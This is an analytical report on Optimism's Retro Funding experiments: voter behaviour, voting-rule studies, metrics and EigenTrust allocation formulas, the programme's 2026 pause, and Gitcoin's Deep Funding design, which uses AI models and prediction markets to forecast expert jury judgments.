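Round 5, which paid for work on the OP Stack, the software behind Optimism, also tested whether experts would divide the money differently from non-experts. Optimism invited developers as guest voters alongside its regular badgeholders, whom it calls citizens. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding 5*, an algorithm scored each person's expertise from their past activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Optimism's *Retro Funding Round 5* reports 84 citizens and 27 guests. All the guests and 29 of the citizens qualified as experts, making 56 experts and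 55 non-experts. Optimism randomly assigned each voter to one category of 20 to 30 projects.

Voters didn't distinguish more sharply between projects with the smaller workload. Four in five gave money to every project in their category, and only 26% gave any project more than 12.5%. The median rule therefore doesn't fully explain Round 5's flat payments, since the ballots were flat too.

Experts were more willing to single out projects, and cast 17 of the 22 steepest ballots. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum would have received another 146,000 OP, but the overall spread of payments would have changed only slightly.

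Optimism then showed people the citizens' and guests' allocations without saying which was which, and asked which was more accurate. According to Cervone's notes, about 80% preferred the expert guests' version. The official figure, in Optimism's *Citizenship learnings 2024*, is 70% of 28 people, or about 20. Thirteen of the 28 were guest voters, and Optimism doesn't report their answers separately. If all thirteen preferred the guests' allocation, only about seven of the other fifteen did. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the experts were more accurate, and may mostly show that experts agree with each other.

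Experts also tend to have interests in the outcome. Cuesta Cañada noted after Round 3 that badgeholders who know a field usually work in it. By Round 5, more than half of the citizens and more than half of the guests had received awards from Optimism, either for their contributions or through Retro Funding. Voters were supposed to skip projects in which they had a conflict of interest, but they declared only 19 conflicts in 2,926 votes.

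### Volunteers and a new default

Round 6 reversed the experiment by rewarding work on Optimism's governance, which citizens knew well, and inviting guests from the wider community. Optimism first tried to pick guests at random from its social media followers, but only 2% accepted. It then asked for volunteers, got more than 200 in two days, and drew guests from them. Optimism's *Retro Funding Round 6* records ballots from 78 citizens and 60 guests. In Michael's forum thread *Retro Funding 6*, where voters explained their choices, one voter counted 22 and 20 projects in two categories and more than 46 in the third.

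Payments were less evenly distributed this time. Cervone (2024), in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)*, found that a project in the top tenth received 2.5 times as much as the median project. Only 12% of voters funded every project in their category, down from 80%, and the number of ballots that gave projects nearly equal amounts fell from 35 to one.

Voters may have learned from Round 5, but the voting software had also changed. Voters first rated each project's impact and then chose a curve to convert the ratings into money, and in Round 6 the default curve was steep. Cervone thinks this may have influenced their choices. If so, the amounts on a ballot partly reflect the form's design.

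In a second blind poll, citizens and Optimism Foundation staff thought the citizens' allocation was more accurate, but the top delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, preferred the guests' version. Citizens then voted on how much the guests' ballots should count. Of 48 voters, 28 chose full weight and nine chose the minimum of 10% (Citizens' House, *Retro Funding Round 6*, 2024).

OSO's own results suggest that visibility still mattered. It received 88,000 OP for its reports and data analysis, the largest payment in the round, and 36,000 OP for the data systems underneath, which Cervone describes as a much larger effort. Cervone is not a neutral judge of OSO's work, and more effort doesn't guarantee more impact. But the complaint is somewhat more credible because OSO had done so well from its visible work.

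### Would another voting rule help?

Two studies from 2025 compare the rules Optimism used and assess whether it could do better. In both, every voter divides an equal budget among the projects, and a rule turns the ballots into a single allocation. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) measures a voter's dissatisfaction by adding up the gaps between that allocation and the one the voter truly wants.

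Taking the mean of the ballots gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one voter wants 75% for project A and 25% for B, and another wants everything for B. The mean gives A 37.5% and B 62.5%, so the first voter is 37.5 points from their ideal on each project, or 75 in total. If that voter claims to want 100% for A, the result is an even split and the total gap falls to 50. *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* also points out that Optimism studies its ballots to improve later rounds, so it will draw the wrong conclusions if voters misreport their preferences.

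For a single project, the median removes this incentive, because a voter who is above the median can't raise it by voting higher. But the medians of several projects rarely add up to 100%, so Optimism rescaled them, which brings the incentive back.

Briman and colleagues recommend a method called moving phantoms, which avoids rescaling. It adds artificial votes, the phantoms, numbering one more than the real voters. The phantoms start at 0% and rise until the medians add up to exactly 100%. In the "majoritarian" version they rise one at a time. Here is an example with three voters and four phantoms:

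| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Voter 2 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Voter 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Mean | 46.7 | 30 | 23.3 | 100 |
| Median | 60 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Median, rescaled | 54.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 100 |
| Majoritarian phantoms | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

The process stops with the phantoms at 100, 50, 0 and 0. Project A's seven votes are then 0, 0, 10, 50, 60, 70 and 100, and the middle one is 50.

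Briman and colleagues check each rule against seven conditions, including that more support never lowers a project's share, that a voter never does better by not voting, and that voting honestly is always the best strategy. Majoritarian phantoms meet six of the conditions, the mean meets five, quadratic voting meets two, and the rule from Round 3 meets none.

Majoritarian phantoms fail the proportionality condition. If two of three voters give everything to A and the third gives everything to B, B gets nothing. The method would probably not fix the flattening problem, because it can still disregard strong support from a minority who understand a project.

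The study also tested the rules on ballots from Round 4, with 108 voters and 229 projects. It measured the cost of bribery as the number of tokens that voters would have to move to raise one project's share by a given amount. It also measured how many voters an attacker would have to remove, how far small random changes shifted the result, and how much a single voter could change it. Majoritarian phantoms did best on all four measures. In further simulations with artificial ballots, they came third for closeness to the "ground truth", behind quadratic voting and the mean, and their differences from the median rules were mostly not statistically significant.

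The simulation draws that ground truth at random and makes each ballot half ground truth and half independent noise, which largely averages out with many voters. Real voters may share the same mistake, for example by overrating a famous project, and a rule that uses only their ballots can't detect that.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* comes to a different recommendation, quadratic voting. It simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, and scored how far an attack changed the allocation, with 0 meaning no change:

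| Rule | Attack by voters | Attack by projects and their supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013–0.018 | About 0.25 |
| Median | 0.04–0.07 | About 9,233 |
| Mean | 0.4–0.5 | About 9,166 |

The enormous scores in the last column provide little information about attacks by a few people. With 374 projects of roughly equal size, the study's formula gives a score of about 9,200 when one project gains around half the pool. Under the mean, a project needs about half of all votes to gain that much. The study also models a different attack for each rule, so differences between the scores partly reflect differences between the attacks. It warns that voters who meet round after round could learn to collude under quadratic voting, and suggests rotating them.

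Neither study measures how much bribery or strategic voting took place in Optimism's rounds. Cervone chose not to look for collusion in the Round 3 ballots, and said Optimism's developers had already done their own checks.

### Ranking and pricing

OSO concluded that people are good at ranking projects but bad at saying how much more one is worth than another. There is stronger evidence for the second claim. In Round 5, experts agreed on which projects were best but differed widely in how much they gave them. The change in ballots after Optimism introduced a steep default in Round 6 also suggests that people are bad at judging relative worth.

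People seem to rank projects better when they know the work well. Non-experts in Round 5 agreed less about the top projects than experts did. In the research and development category, even experts seem to have struggled to tell projects apart. Voters agreed less in Round 6 about both the best and the worst projects, and every project but one in that round's largest category received at least one vote of no confidence.

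OSO's evidence is also weaker than its list of lessons suggests. When a forum member asked for the sources, Cervone offered screenshots from reviews with badgeholders and personal notes, but not the raw survey results. OSO also has an interest in these lessons, since it supplies the data that would replace some of the voters' judgment.

Buterin's claim is therefore only partly right. People who know a field can often agree on which past work was most useful, but a funder also has to decide how much to pay, and the voters didn't agree on that.

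One response is to ask voters only for comparisons and let software work out the amounts. The app Pairwise did this by showing badgeholders two projects at a time. Only five badgeholders used it to make lists in Round 3. In Round 5, many of its users cast less uniform ballots than other voters, but people with stronger opinions may have been more likely to try it.

### Experts or informed citizens

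Some citizens objected to experts taking over. One replied to OSO that "no group of experts will be better voters in general" than well-informed citizens who talk to each other and consult experts when needed. The citizen also argued that people learn to judge well by holding real responsibility and become apathetic without it, and proposed that citizens be allowed, but not required, to delegate their vote to an expert of their choice for one round at a time.

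In *Joan's RPGF5 Reflections*, Joan, one of the non-experts in the Round 5 experiment, recalls that Optimism told experts not to interact with the non-experts. This kept the two groups separate for comparison, but it also meant that Optimism tested citizens who couldn't ask the experts anything. Citizens who had heard the experts' reasons might have voted differently.

Optimism accepted part of this argument, concluding that knowledge of a field leads to more accurate allocations but that experts shouldn't make every decision. It proposed dividing the process into smaller decisions, with experts measuring impact and a broader group deciding questions that need less specialist knowledge. This would also reduce the time each citizen needs to become well informed. One badgeholder reported spending hundreds of hours on Round 3.

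## Optimism's switch to metrics and evaluation formulas

Because badgeholders couldn't agree on how much to pay each project, Optimism tried calculating the amounts from data. It began in Round 4, in the summer of 2024, when badgeholders voted on metrics instead of projects. In 2025 it asked them to choose between complete formulas, which it called evaluation algorithms. It dropped that vote after one season, and in January 2026 it paused the whole programme.

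### Voting on metrics

Round 4 rewarded apps on the Superchain, Optimism's name for the group of networks that run its software. OSO scored each app on 16 metrics, such as the network fees its users paid and the number of new users it brought in. Badgeholders then decided how much each metric should count. *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* (Cervone, 2024) describes a ballot as a weighting function that treats every project the same way.

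Suppose a round has two projects and two metrics:

| | Network fees | Trusted users |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | $900 (90%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Project B | $100 (10%) | 3,000 (60%) |

A voter who puts 60% of the weight on fees and 40% on users gives A

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

and B the other 30%. The software does this for every ballot and combines the results. No voter has to have heard of B for B to get its share, which removes one of the main problems with Round 3. But a friend of B who can see the table can put all the weight on users and raise B's share to 60%. Some badgeholders complained that voters could work backwards in this way, according to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, because the voting software showed how projects performed on each metric.

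Four of the metrics also came in a logarithmic version, which shrinks the gap between large and small projects. If the voter above picks logarithmic fees, A's share of the fee metric falls from 90% to about 60%, and its share of the money from 70% to 52%. Optimism concluded that voters didn't clearly understand this choice. Optimism itself explained the scale slightly wrongly, saying that a project with 1,000 transactions should receive half as much as one with 10,000. A plain logarithm gives three quarters (the base-10 logarithms are 3 and 4), and half is correct only if the scale starts at 100 transactions.

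### Steep payments and three blocs

Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* reports that 108 badgeholders divided 10 million OP among 230 projects in Round 4, typically using five metrics each. The top fifth of projects received around 70% of the OP. A project in the top tenth received 117,000 OP, nine times the median of 13,000. In Round 3, a project in the top tenth received about twice the median.

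The distribution was this steep because a few apps have most of the users, so paying in proportion to use gives those apps most of the money. This fixes the flat payments of the other rounds, but it isn't evidence that the new amounts were more accurate.

Participants mostly liked the change. Badgeholders spent an average of two hours on voting, down from 16 in Round 3, and 71% of those who answered a survey thought metrics measured impact more accurately than reviewing projects one by one. Among recipients who answered, 60% were satisfied or very satisfied with the overall allocation, and 40% had expected more for their own project. A survey of all applicants would probably have found less satisfaction, since about 40% of them failed the eligibility rules and received nothing.

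Cervone used a clustering algorithm to sort the ballots into three blocs and calculated what each bloc would have paid on its own:

| Bloc | Share of voters | What they favoured | Top-tenth project compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | About 25% | Network fees (47% of their weight on average) | 16 to 1 |
| Balanced | Just over 20% | Logarithmic fees and transactions | 6 to 1 |
| Trust | Just over 50% | Activity by trusted users | Close to the actual 9 to 1 |

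Voters still disagreed about how much the best projects should get, then, but they now expressed it through their choice of metrics.

Badgeholders could also choose only from the metrics OSO had managed to produce. In a survey before the round, 39% of them preferred to reward the quality of network activity and 16% its growth, but on the ballots, growth metrics got 41% of the weight and quality metrics 9%. Only 38 people took the survey, so they may not have been typical. But Cervone also suggests that the quality metrics were weak, and that stronger candidates, such as how efficiently an app uses the network, had not made the final list.

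Ten of the 16 metrics relied on a model meant to identify real people from their past activity. Some apps create a new wallet for each user, and because those wallets have no past activity, the model mostly missed these users. Checking whether code was open source was also hard. Four in five ballots included a bonus for open-source code, and 94 projects qualified, but outside auditors found 20 problems among them. For example, five projects had not verified their running code, so nobody could tell whether it matched the code they had published.

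### Choosing between formulas

Optimism promised measurement and consistency for 2025, partly because payments in Rounds 5 and 6 had varied so little and partly because yearly rule changes made the programme hard to rely on. Season 7 had two "missions", one for apps and one for developer tools, each with a budget of 8 million OP. *Improving metrics and evaluation algos for Retro Funding* (2025) explains that each budget was split evenly into six monthly payments for work from February to July.

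Badgeholders chose one of three algorithms for each mission. The three for apps differed in how they treated change over time. If an app had 100 transactions last month and 150 this month, its adoption score is 150, its growth score is 50, and its retention score is 100, the lower of the two months. The winner, Goldilocks, favoured retention, so an app earned less from a one-month spike than from steady use.

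For developer tools, badgeholders chose the Arcturus algorithm, which favoured established tools, over Bellatrix, which favoured fast-growing ones, and Canopus, which favoured tools with active developer communities. Under the voting rules set out in Carl Cervone's *Retro Funding S7*, at least 44 badgeholders had to take part, each could approve more than one algorithm, and the winner needed at least 22 approvals.

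The choice of algorithm may have mattered less than the descriptions suggest. In simulations with earlier applicants, three tools (Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin and wevm) ranked in the top five under all three algorithms. One voter would have preferred a choice that offered "more winners, rather than different winners."

### Inside Arcturus

A developer tool may have no users on the network and earn no fees there, so Arcturus had to trace its value through the apps that use it. Open Source Observer's *S7* (2025) describes the process:

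1. Check eligibility. A tool needs public code with recent activity. It also needs either three active apps that depend on it or ten of those apps' developers who have engaged with it on GitHub.
2. Give every app, tool and developer a starting score. An app's score depends on its transactions, fees and users over the past 180 days. A tool's depends on how many packages it has published and on its stars and forks, which are GitHub's counts of bookmarks and copies. Developers get theirs from the apps they work on.
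3. Draw the links. An app links to a tool if the tool appears in the app's software bill of materials, which is a list of the code inside it. Apps also link to their developers, and developers link to the tools they engage with.
4. Pass trust along the links. Each app divides its trust among its tools in proportion to the weight of each link.
5. Remove ineligible tools, rescale the remaining scores to add up to 1, and multiply by the month's budget.

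Suppose app X has 60 units of trust and app Y has 40. X uses tools P and Q, while Y uses only Q. If all links have equal weight, X gives 30 to each tool and Y gives 40 to Q, so P gets 30 and Q gets 70. If X's link to P has three times the weight of its link to Q, P gets 45 and Q gets 55.

The full calculation, called EigenTrust, also mixes in the starting scores. It repeats this step until the numbers settle:

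t ← αp + (1 − α)Cᵀt

Here t is the list of trust scores, p is the list of starting scores, C is the table of link weights (with each row scaled to sum to 1), and α sets how much the starting scores count. OSO computes t once for the links between apps and tools and once for the links through developers, then adds the two results, giving more weight to the first.

OSO chose EigenTrust partly because people can inflate raw GitHub figures. But if the code follows OSO's documentation, those figures still had a large effect. In the calculation for apps and tools, a tool's final score is proportional to

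s + (1 − α)r

where s is the tool's own starting score and r is the trust it receives from apps. Across all tools, s adds up to 1 and r adds up to at most 1. Stars, forks and package counts therefore carry more total weight than the apps' use of the tools, and a high α, which Arcturus had, widens the gap. Suppose P is famous and has a starting score of 0.8, against 0.2 for Q, and α is 0.5. Even if apps send only 30% of their trust to P, P ends up with 63% of the money.

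OSO draws just one link between an app and a tool for each package registry (a public catalogue such as npm), however many of the tool's packages the app uses. Maintainers therefore can't gain extra links by splitting a library in two. But having more packages also raises a tool's starting score, so splitting could still help a little.

Links through developers lose weight with age. In the forum thread, Carl Cervone gave the formula as

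weight = w × e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / h

where w is the original weight, t is the link's age in years and h is the setting that controls the decay. With h at 0.5, a year-old link keeps 25% of its weight. OSO's documentation instead multiplies the setting by the age, which would leave 61%. The two versions also work in opposite directions, since a larger setting slows the decay in one and speeds it up in the other. A forum member who asked about the setting had understood it the wrong way round. Applicants can't check their results if the published formula differs from the one in use.

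The final step applied a minimum and a maximum payment. *Retro-Funding*, Optimism's public code for the programme, shows a minimum of 200 OP and a maximum of 5% of the monthly budget. That budget was about 1.33 million OP per mission, so the maximum was about 66,700 OP.

### Corrections during the season

Because payments were monthly, OSO could fix mistakes before the next one. Anyone could report a problem or propose new code. By the second month the data included new metrics for Worldchain, one of the Superchain's networks. OSO also addressed part of the problem from Round 4 by adding support for EIP-4337, the standard behind many apps that create wallets for their users.

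For developer tools, the main correction was to give dependency links different weights. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that this "significantly improved the signal quality" of the graph, but gives no measurement. OSO still had to separate direct dependencies from indirect ones more clearly. A bill of materials can list both a library that the app's developers chose and another that the chosen library depends on, and the two may deserve very different credit.

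According to *Optimism Gov Summary*, the April payment gave 2.6 million OP to 206 projects. Builders told Optimism that they strongly preferred regular payments to large, infrequent ones. They also needed the formula to stay fairly stable. Optimism acknowledged that frequent large changes to it would create risk for recipients, even when the changes were improvements.

### Why Optimism dropped the vote

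Optimism ended voting on algorithms after Season 7. Badgeholders had found the trade-offs hard to understand, and many said they had picked the algorithm that was best for their favourite projects. This brought back much of the favouritism that Optimism had hoped to remove by ending direct votes on projects.

Voters who see the likely winners can vote for friends, but hiding the results wouldn't clearly have been better, because voters might then have had no practical way to tell whether a formula worked. One badgeholder complained in March that nobody could see how the chosen algorithm would treat the actual applicants, because projects were still signing up.

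In Season 8, OSO took charge of the algorithms, with oversight from the Optimism Foundation. Citizens could still vote on budgets and on what the money was for. OSO now supplied the data, maintained the formula and helped judge whether the programme worked, which gave it a lot of influence. Optimism hoped that other organisations would eventually propose competing algorithms.

Optimism also cut Retro Funding's budget. After Season 7, OSO and the Foundation compared Optimism's spending programmes by how much each had increased total value locked, the money deposited in apps on the network. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* describes Retro Funding's return as "unclear" and reports cuts from 8 million to 3.65 million OP for developer tools and to 1.35 million for apps. Deposits are a reasonable measure for a lending app but a poor one for a debugger. Optimism accepted that an unclear return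 didn't mean the programme had no impact.

### The 2026 pause

On 8 January 2026, in *Season 9* (2026), Optimism announced that it would pause Retro Funding for at least 12 months. It wanted to focus on business customers and on its own software, which it called the core public good it provides. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) ruled out retroactive missions in Seasons 9 and 10, saying that letting the community allocate money "no longer aligns with our current business or governance strategy." Optimism did not attribute the decision to problems with the algorithms in either announcement.

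The January announcement also said the Foundation might propose reallocating some or all of the roughly 775 million OP reserved for Retro Funding, but the guide said a proposal would come during Season 9, which ended on 3 June. No reallocation seems to have taken place. In August, Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) still listed 777.6 million OP as preserved for future retroactive rewards.

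Optimism's voting record shows that voters did approve the reallocation of a different reserve, moving 546.9 million OP from airdrops, which are free distributions of tokens to users, into a new Strategic Ecosystem Fund. The fund is much less open than the metrics-based programme, whose data and formulas anyone could download. In Optimism's *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund*, the Foundation says it will not disclose the terms of individual deals because doing so would weaken its position in negotiations.

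Retro Funding is still paused, and Optimism forecasts no payments from it through April 2027. According to the August update, Optimism started no new missions after Season 7, but this seems to conflict with other records. Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) shows that the Season 8 mission for apps was approved in July 2025, and the public code has a results folder for August 2025. Rounds 2 to 6 and Season 7 account for 76.4 million of the 81.4 million OP that Optimism had committed. The remaining 5 million equals Season 8's combined budget, so Optimism probably ran Season 8 and counted it as part of Season 7 in the update.

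For developers, the pause is a version of the hold-up problem. Someone who started a tool in 2025 hoping for a reward in 2026 may have judged the formula correctly and still received nothing, because Optimism changed its plans and its reserve of 777.6 million OP doesn't oblige it to pay anyone.

### Did the money cause anything?

Retroactive funding could increase useful work in two ways. Recipients can use the money to do more work, as they could with any grant, and the prospect of a reward can attract people to start work before they are paid. Most of the evidence is about what recipients do after they are paid.

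OSO has looked for such effects since its two-year review. In *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, Cervone reports that the number of developers working on Round 3 projects rose after the round, even relative to cryptocurrency projects that had never received retroactive funding. But Round 3's voters chose projects they already knew and valued, which might well have outgrown the others even without the money, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the growth the funding caused.

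The Season 7 data have similar problems. Open Source Observer (OSO) notes that the rules were public, so teams that knew they would score well were more likely to apply. Many teams also received other grants or incentives at the same time. OSO therefore called it "impossible with current data" to isolate Retro Funding's contribution.

At least one developer appears to have responded to the prospect of a reward. The team behind CodeTracer, a debugger, wrote on Optimism's forum that it had planned its open-source release around the programme. The team had always hoped to release the code eventually, so the programme may have changed only the date. The team was also an applicant and was arguing for Bellatrix, the algorithm most likely to favour a new tool.

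Better evidence comes from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays in advance of results. It gives open-source projects contracts for specific work, worth at least €50,000 and lasting 6 to 24 months. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compared 12 repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects (the Python Package Index, RubyGems, Fortran and curl) with 62 unfunded repositories. The unfunded repositories were chosen to be similar in popularity and in how much other software depends on them.

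The study used a method called generalized synthetic control. It finds patterns that the unfunded repositories have in common, works out how closely each funded repository followed those patterns before it got money, and uses them to estimate what would have happened without the contract. The gap between that estimate and the actual result is the estimated effect:

| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
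|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the funding had no effect. Domenech Burin treats the first four results as significant and concludes that the money led existing contributors to do more but did not attract new ones. The estimates vary widely between projects, so Domenech Burin uses them to indicate the direction of the effects, not their precise size.

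The results are weaker than the percentages suggest. The study tested seven outcomes, and if we divide the usual 5% threshold by seven to account for this, only commits and new issues pass. The drop in releases narrowly misses the undivided 5% threshold, and a funder might reasonably worry about a project whose developers write much more code but publish fewer versions. The study also reports 54 quarters of pre-funding data starting in 2015, which can't be right because they would run to 2028. Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund.

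The contracts also paid for work that would itself show up as more activity. For example, the fund paid curl's developers to work through 122 known bugs, so more code changes were to be expected. The study doesn't measure whether the software became safer or more useful to the people who rely on it. Its results make it fairly likely that paying maintainers for specified work gets more work done, but they can't show whether the prospect of a later payment alone would do the same.

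Domenech Burin suggests that projects the fund shortlisted but couldn't afford would make a better comparison group, but those projects had not agreed to let researchers use their data. Optimism could try something similar with Round 3 by comparing projects that narrowly qualified for payment with those that narrowly missed. Campaigning by applicants would complicate the comparison, since the teams that pushed hardest for votes may also have been the most likely to keep building.

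## Deep Funding: AI models that predict what a jury would say

Optimism's badgeholders knew too little about many projects to decide how much funding they should get, and its formulas could reward only what the data measured. Deep Funding tries to avoid both problems by having people who know the code judge a sample of the projects and using AI models to predict how those people would have judged the rest.

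Buterin proposed the idea in December 2024. A guide posted on Gitcoin's forum a week later, *Deep Funding*, explains the problems with existing methods. Applicants campaign in public when a large group of voters decides, and lobby members in private when a small committee does. Either way, someone has to evaluate every project, so the work grows with the number of applicants.

### Credit along a graph

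Deep Funding asks one question many times over: what percentage of the credit for project A belongs to project B? The original design has four steps:

1. Organisers draw up a dependency graph, which is a map of which software projects rely on which others.
2. Anyone can enter a model that assigns a share of the credit to every link in the graph.
3. Jurors, who are people with expert knowledge of the software, judge a random sample of the links.
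4. The model that comes closest to the jurors' answers sets the shares for the whole graph, and the money follows those shares.

Buterin's first pilot offered $250,000: $170,000 for the software projects and $80,000 for the people who built the models. The graph had about 40,000 links, far more than any jury could judge.

A dishonest model builder could exploit the sampling. If jurors check 200 of 40,000 links and a builder inflates the share of a friend's library, there is only a 1 in 200 chance that jurors will check that link. Even if they do, one bad answer in 200 would barely hurt the model's score.

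### Three weights

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, set out the version that Gitcoin adopted for GG24. It has three kinds of weight:

| Weight | Question | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem to project | How much of the credit for Ethereum belongs to this project? | The shares of all projects add up to 1 |
| Originality score | How much of the project's credit belongs to its own developers? | Between 0 and 1, and the rest goes to dependencies |
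| Project to dependency | How much of the credit passed on belongs to this dependency? | The shares of all the project's dependencies add up to 1 |

Yeung and colleagues suggest that Brave, a web browser built from Google's Chromium code, might have an originality score of 0.2. Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, might have 0.8 because its developers try to use few dependencies.

With a budget of B, a project with weight W and originality O keeps

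B × W × O

and a dependency with a share D of what the project passes on receives

B × W × (1 − O) × D

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the round operators' spring 2026 update, gives an example. If go-ethereum, the most widely used software for running Ethereum, has a weight of 10%, it gets $35,000 of the $350,000 budget. With an originality score of 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000. A library with a 20% share of that $7,000 would receive $1,400.

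Making the shares add up to 1 prevents double counting, but if the graph leaves out an important library, the listed ones divide the missing library's share. Yeung and colleagues describe a more general version in which part of the credit goes to "unknown" dependencies, which would at least make the gap visible. Errors also multiply, so if W, 1 − O and D are each 25% too high, the library gets almost twice what it should.

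### Scoring a model against the jury

Jurors see two projects and say which is worth more to Ethereum and by how many times. Organisers then look for the weights that best fit all these answers. Suppose jurors say that A is worth twice as much as B, B three times as much as C, and A ten times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth six times as much as C, so no weights can fit all three.

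Logarithms turn the ratios into differences. An answer that A is worth *k* times as much as B becomes

log w(A) − log w(B) ≈ log k

and software can choose the weights that keep the total error small. With squared errors, the best compromise here gives A about 65%, B 27% and C 8%. Deep Funding has also used the Huber loss, which treats small errors the same way but counts large ones less heavily, so one wild answer has less influence.

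The choice of formula can move a lot of money. Gasquez, who entered both the contest and the market described below, reports in *Deep Funding* that in the trial the Huber loss gave 30% of all credit to the repository (a store of code and documents) that holds proposals for changing Ethereum. Jurors found this unreasonable. Gasquez also complains that nobody has a clear process for choosing the formula.

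In the GG24 contest, a model's error is the sum of the gaps between its weights and the jury's:

error = Σ |model's weight − jury's weight|

If the jury's weights are 50%, 30% and 20% and a model predicts 40%, 40% and 20%, the error is 0.2. Half of that, 10%, is the share of the money that would go to the wrong project by the jury's standard.

Contestants described their methods in a forum thread, *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. One of them, Ash, copied the prices from the prediction market and got an error of 0.3879 on the public leaderboard. A later model, which used facts gathered by an AI search tool, got an error of 0.2504. By the jury's standard, the copied prices would have sent about 19% of the money to the wrong projects, and the later model about 13%. These scores cover only part of the jury's data because the organisers held some back for the final ranking.

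Ash found language models useful but poorly calibrated. They often identified why a project mattered but got the amount badly wrong. They overrated some projects because the word "client" (the software that runs the network) sounds important, and underrated programming languages and tools. Asking a model for a percentage of the funding instead of a score out of 100 helped, and Ash's estimated error on projects left out of the fit fell from about 0.30 to 0.24.

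Then the organisers released 171 of the jurors' comparisons, covering 59 of the 98 projects. For those 59, Ash dropped the AI estimates and fitted the weights directly to the jurors' answers. Ash still had to guess the weights of the other 39. Ash's final three models gave them between 18.85% and 24.5% of the credit in total, a difference of about $20,000 on GG24's budget. The models were therefore least reliable for projects the jury hadn't compared, which are the ones a funder most needs them for.

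Simple data were not much help with the rest. Another contestant, i-anasop, ranked the projects by how much other software depends on them, using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. The ranking's correlation with the jury's weights was −0.13. With fewer than a hundred projects, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero, so it is weak evidence for the contestant's conclusion that dependency data measure "the opposite of importance". The jury gave its highest ratings to clients and technical specifications, which few other projects import. Originality was just as hard to predict. In *Field Notebook*, another contestant's analysis, a project's stars, forks, size and age each had a correlation between −0.12 and 0.12 with its originality score.

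Gitcoin also ran a contest to predict how donors would divide the money in GG23. Its *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports eleven valid entries and a typical error of 0.016 for the winner. If that means 1.6 percentage points of the pool, the error is small for a project that receives 10% but exceeds the entire share of a project that receives 1%. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, Buterin thought the contest was worth refining and wanted to see a prediction market version.

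### A market in the jury's answers

A prediction market sells tokens whose payout depends on a later result. In Deep Funding's main market, anyone can pay $1 for a full set of tokens, one for each project. When the market closes, each token pays the share of $1 that the jury gave its project, so a full set always pays back $1.

Suppose a project's token costs 3 cents and a trader expects the jury to give the project 5%. The trader buys, which pushes the price up, and earns up to 2 cents per token if that estimate is right. The price therefore works as a forecast of the jury's answer, and Deep Funding uses it to set the project's share of the money.

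Traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. It trades using deposited money, called liquidity. The more liquidity it has, the larger a purchase must be to move a price.

Yeung and colleagues see several advantages in using a market instead of a contest. In a contest with free entry, a builder can submit many different models and hope that one scores well by chance. In a market, each forecast needs money behind it, and opposite bets cancel out. A trader can also specialise in a few projects, while a contestant has to submit a weight for every one. Organisers can run the market repeatedly to keep the weights up to date.

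They also argue that market prices can be more accurate than the jury. A small jury's answer is partly noise. If traders don't know who the jurors are, they can't predict that noise, so they should trade until the price matches the project's true value. This argument holds for one juror's quirks but not for mistakes that most jurors share. If most experts overrate famous projects, traders can make money by overrating them too, without knowing any juror's name. Ash did something close to this by looking for patterns in what jurors rewarded in the released answers.

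Gasquez worries instead that arriving early matters more than having a good model. The first trader to spot a wrong price takes most of the profit from correcting it, so a builder who arrives a week later with a better model may earn little.

### Why traders must price projects that nobody checks

In the design for the originality market, jurors evaluate only some of the projects, and traders don't find out which ones until trading is over. Yeung and colleagues compare this to an exam where students have to study every topic because they don't know which ones will come up.

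Suppose there are 98 projects and jurors will evaluate ten. A trader can turn $1 into 98 tokens, one per project. The ten tokens for evaluated projects will pay 10 cents each, and the other 88 will pay nothing. Before the result, the trader can split any token into an UP token and a DOWN token. If the jury gives a project an originality score of 80%, its UP token pays 8 cents and its DOWN token pays 2 cents.

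A trader who thinks a project's UP token is overpriced sells it and keeps the DOWN token. If jurors skip the project, both tokens are worthless. But the trader can't tell which projects they will skip, so it makes sense to correct every price as if the jury were going to check it. If the organisers announced the jury's ten projects before trading, nobody would have a reason to trade on the other 88, and those prices would carry no new information.

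The reasoning depends on jurors choosing projects at random. But the design also has jurors check projects whose prices have been volatile and projects for which somebody has paid for a check, which can distort prices. If developers pay for checks only when they expect a good result, traders should price each project as if a good result were coming, and the prices of unchecked projects will be too high.

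Gasquez asks why Deep Funding needs a market at all. If jurors have compared enough projects to settle the market, organisers could use those comparisons to set the payments directly. This objection seems good for the 98 main projects, because a small jury could cover all of them. It is weaker for dependencies, because there are thousands of links to judge.

### The 2025 trial

The operators tested the contest and the market side by side in late 2025 using the same jury data. Expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 repositories.

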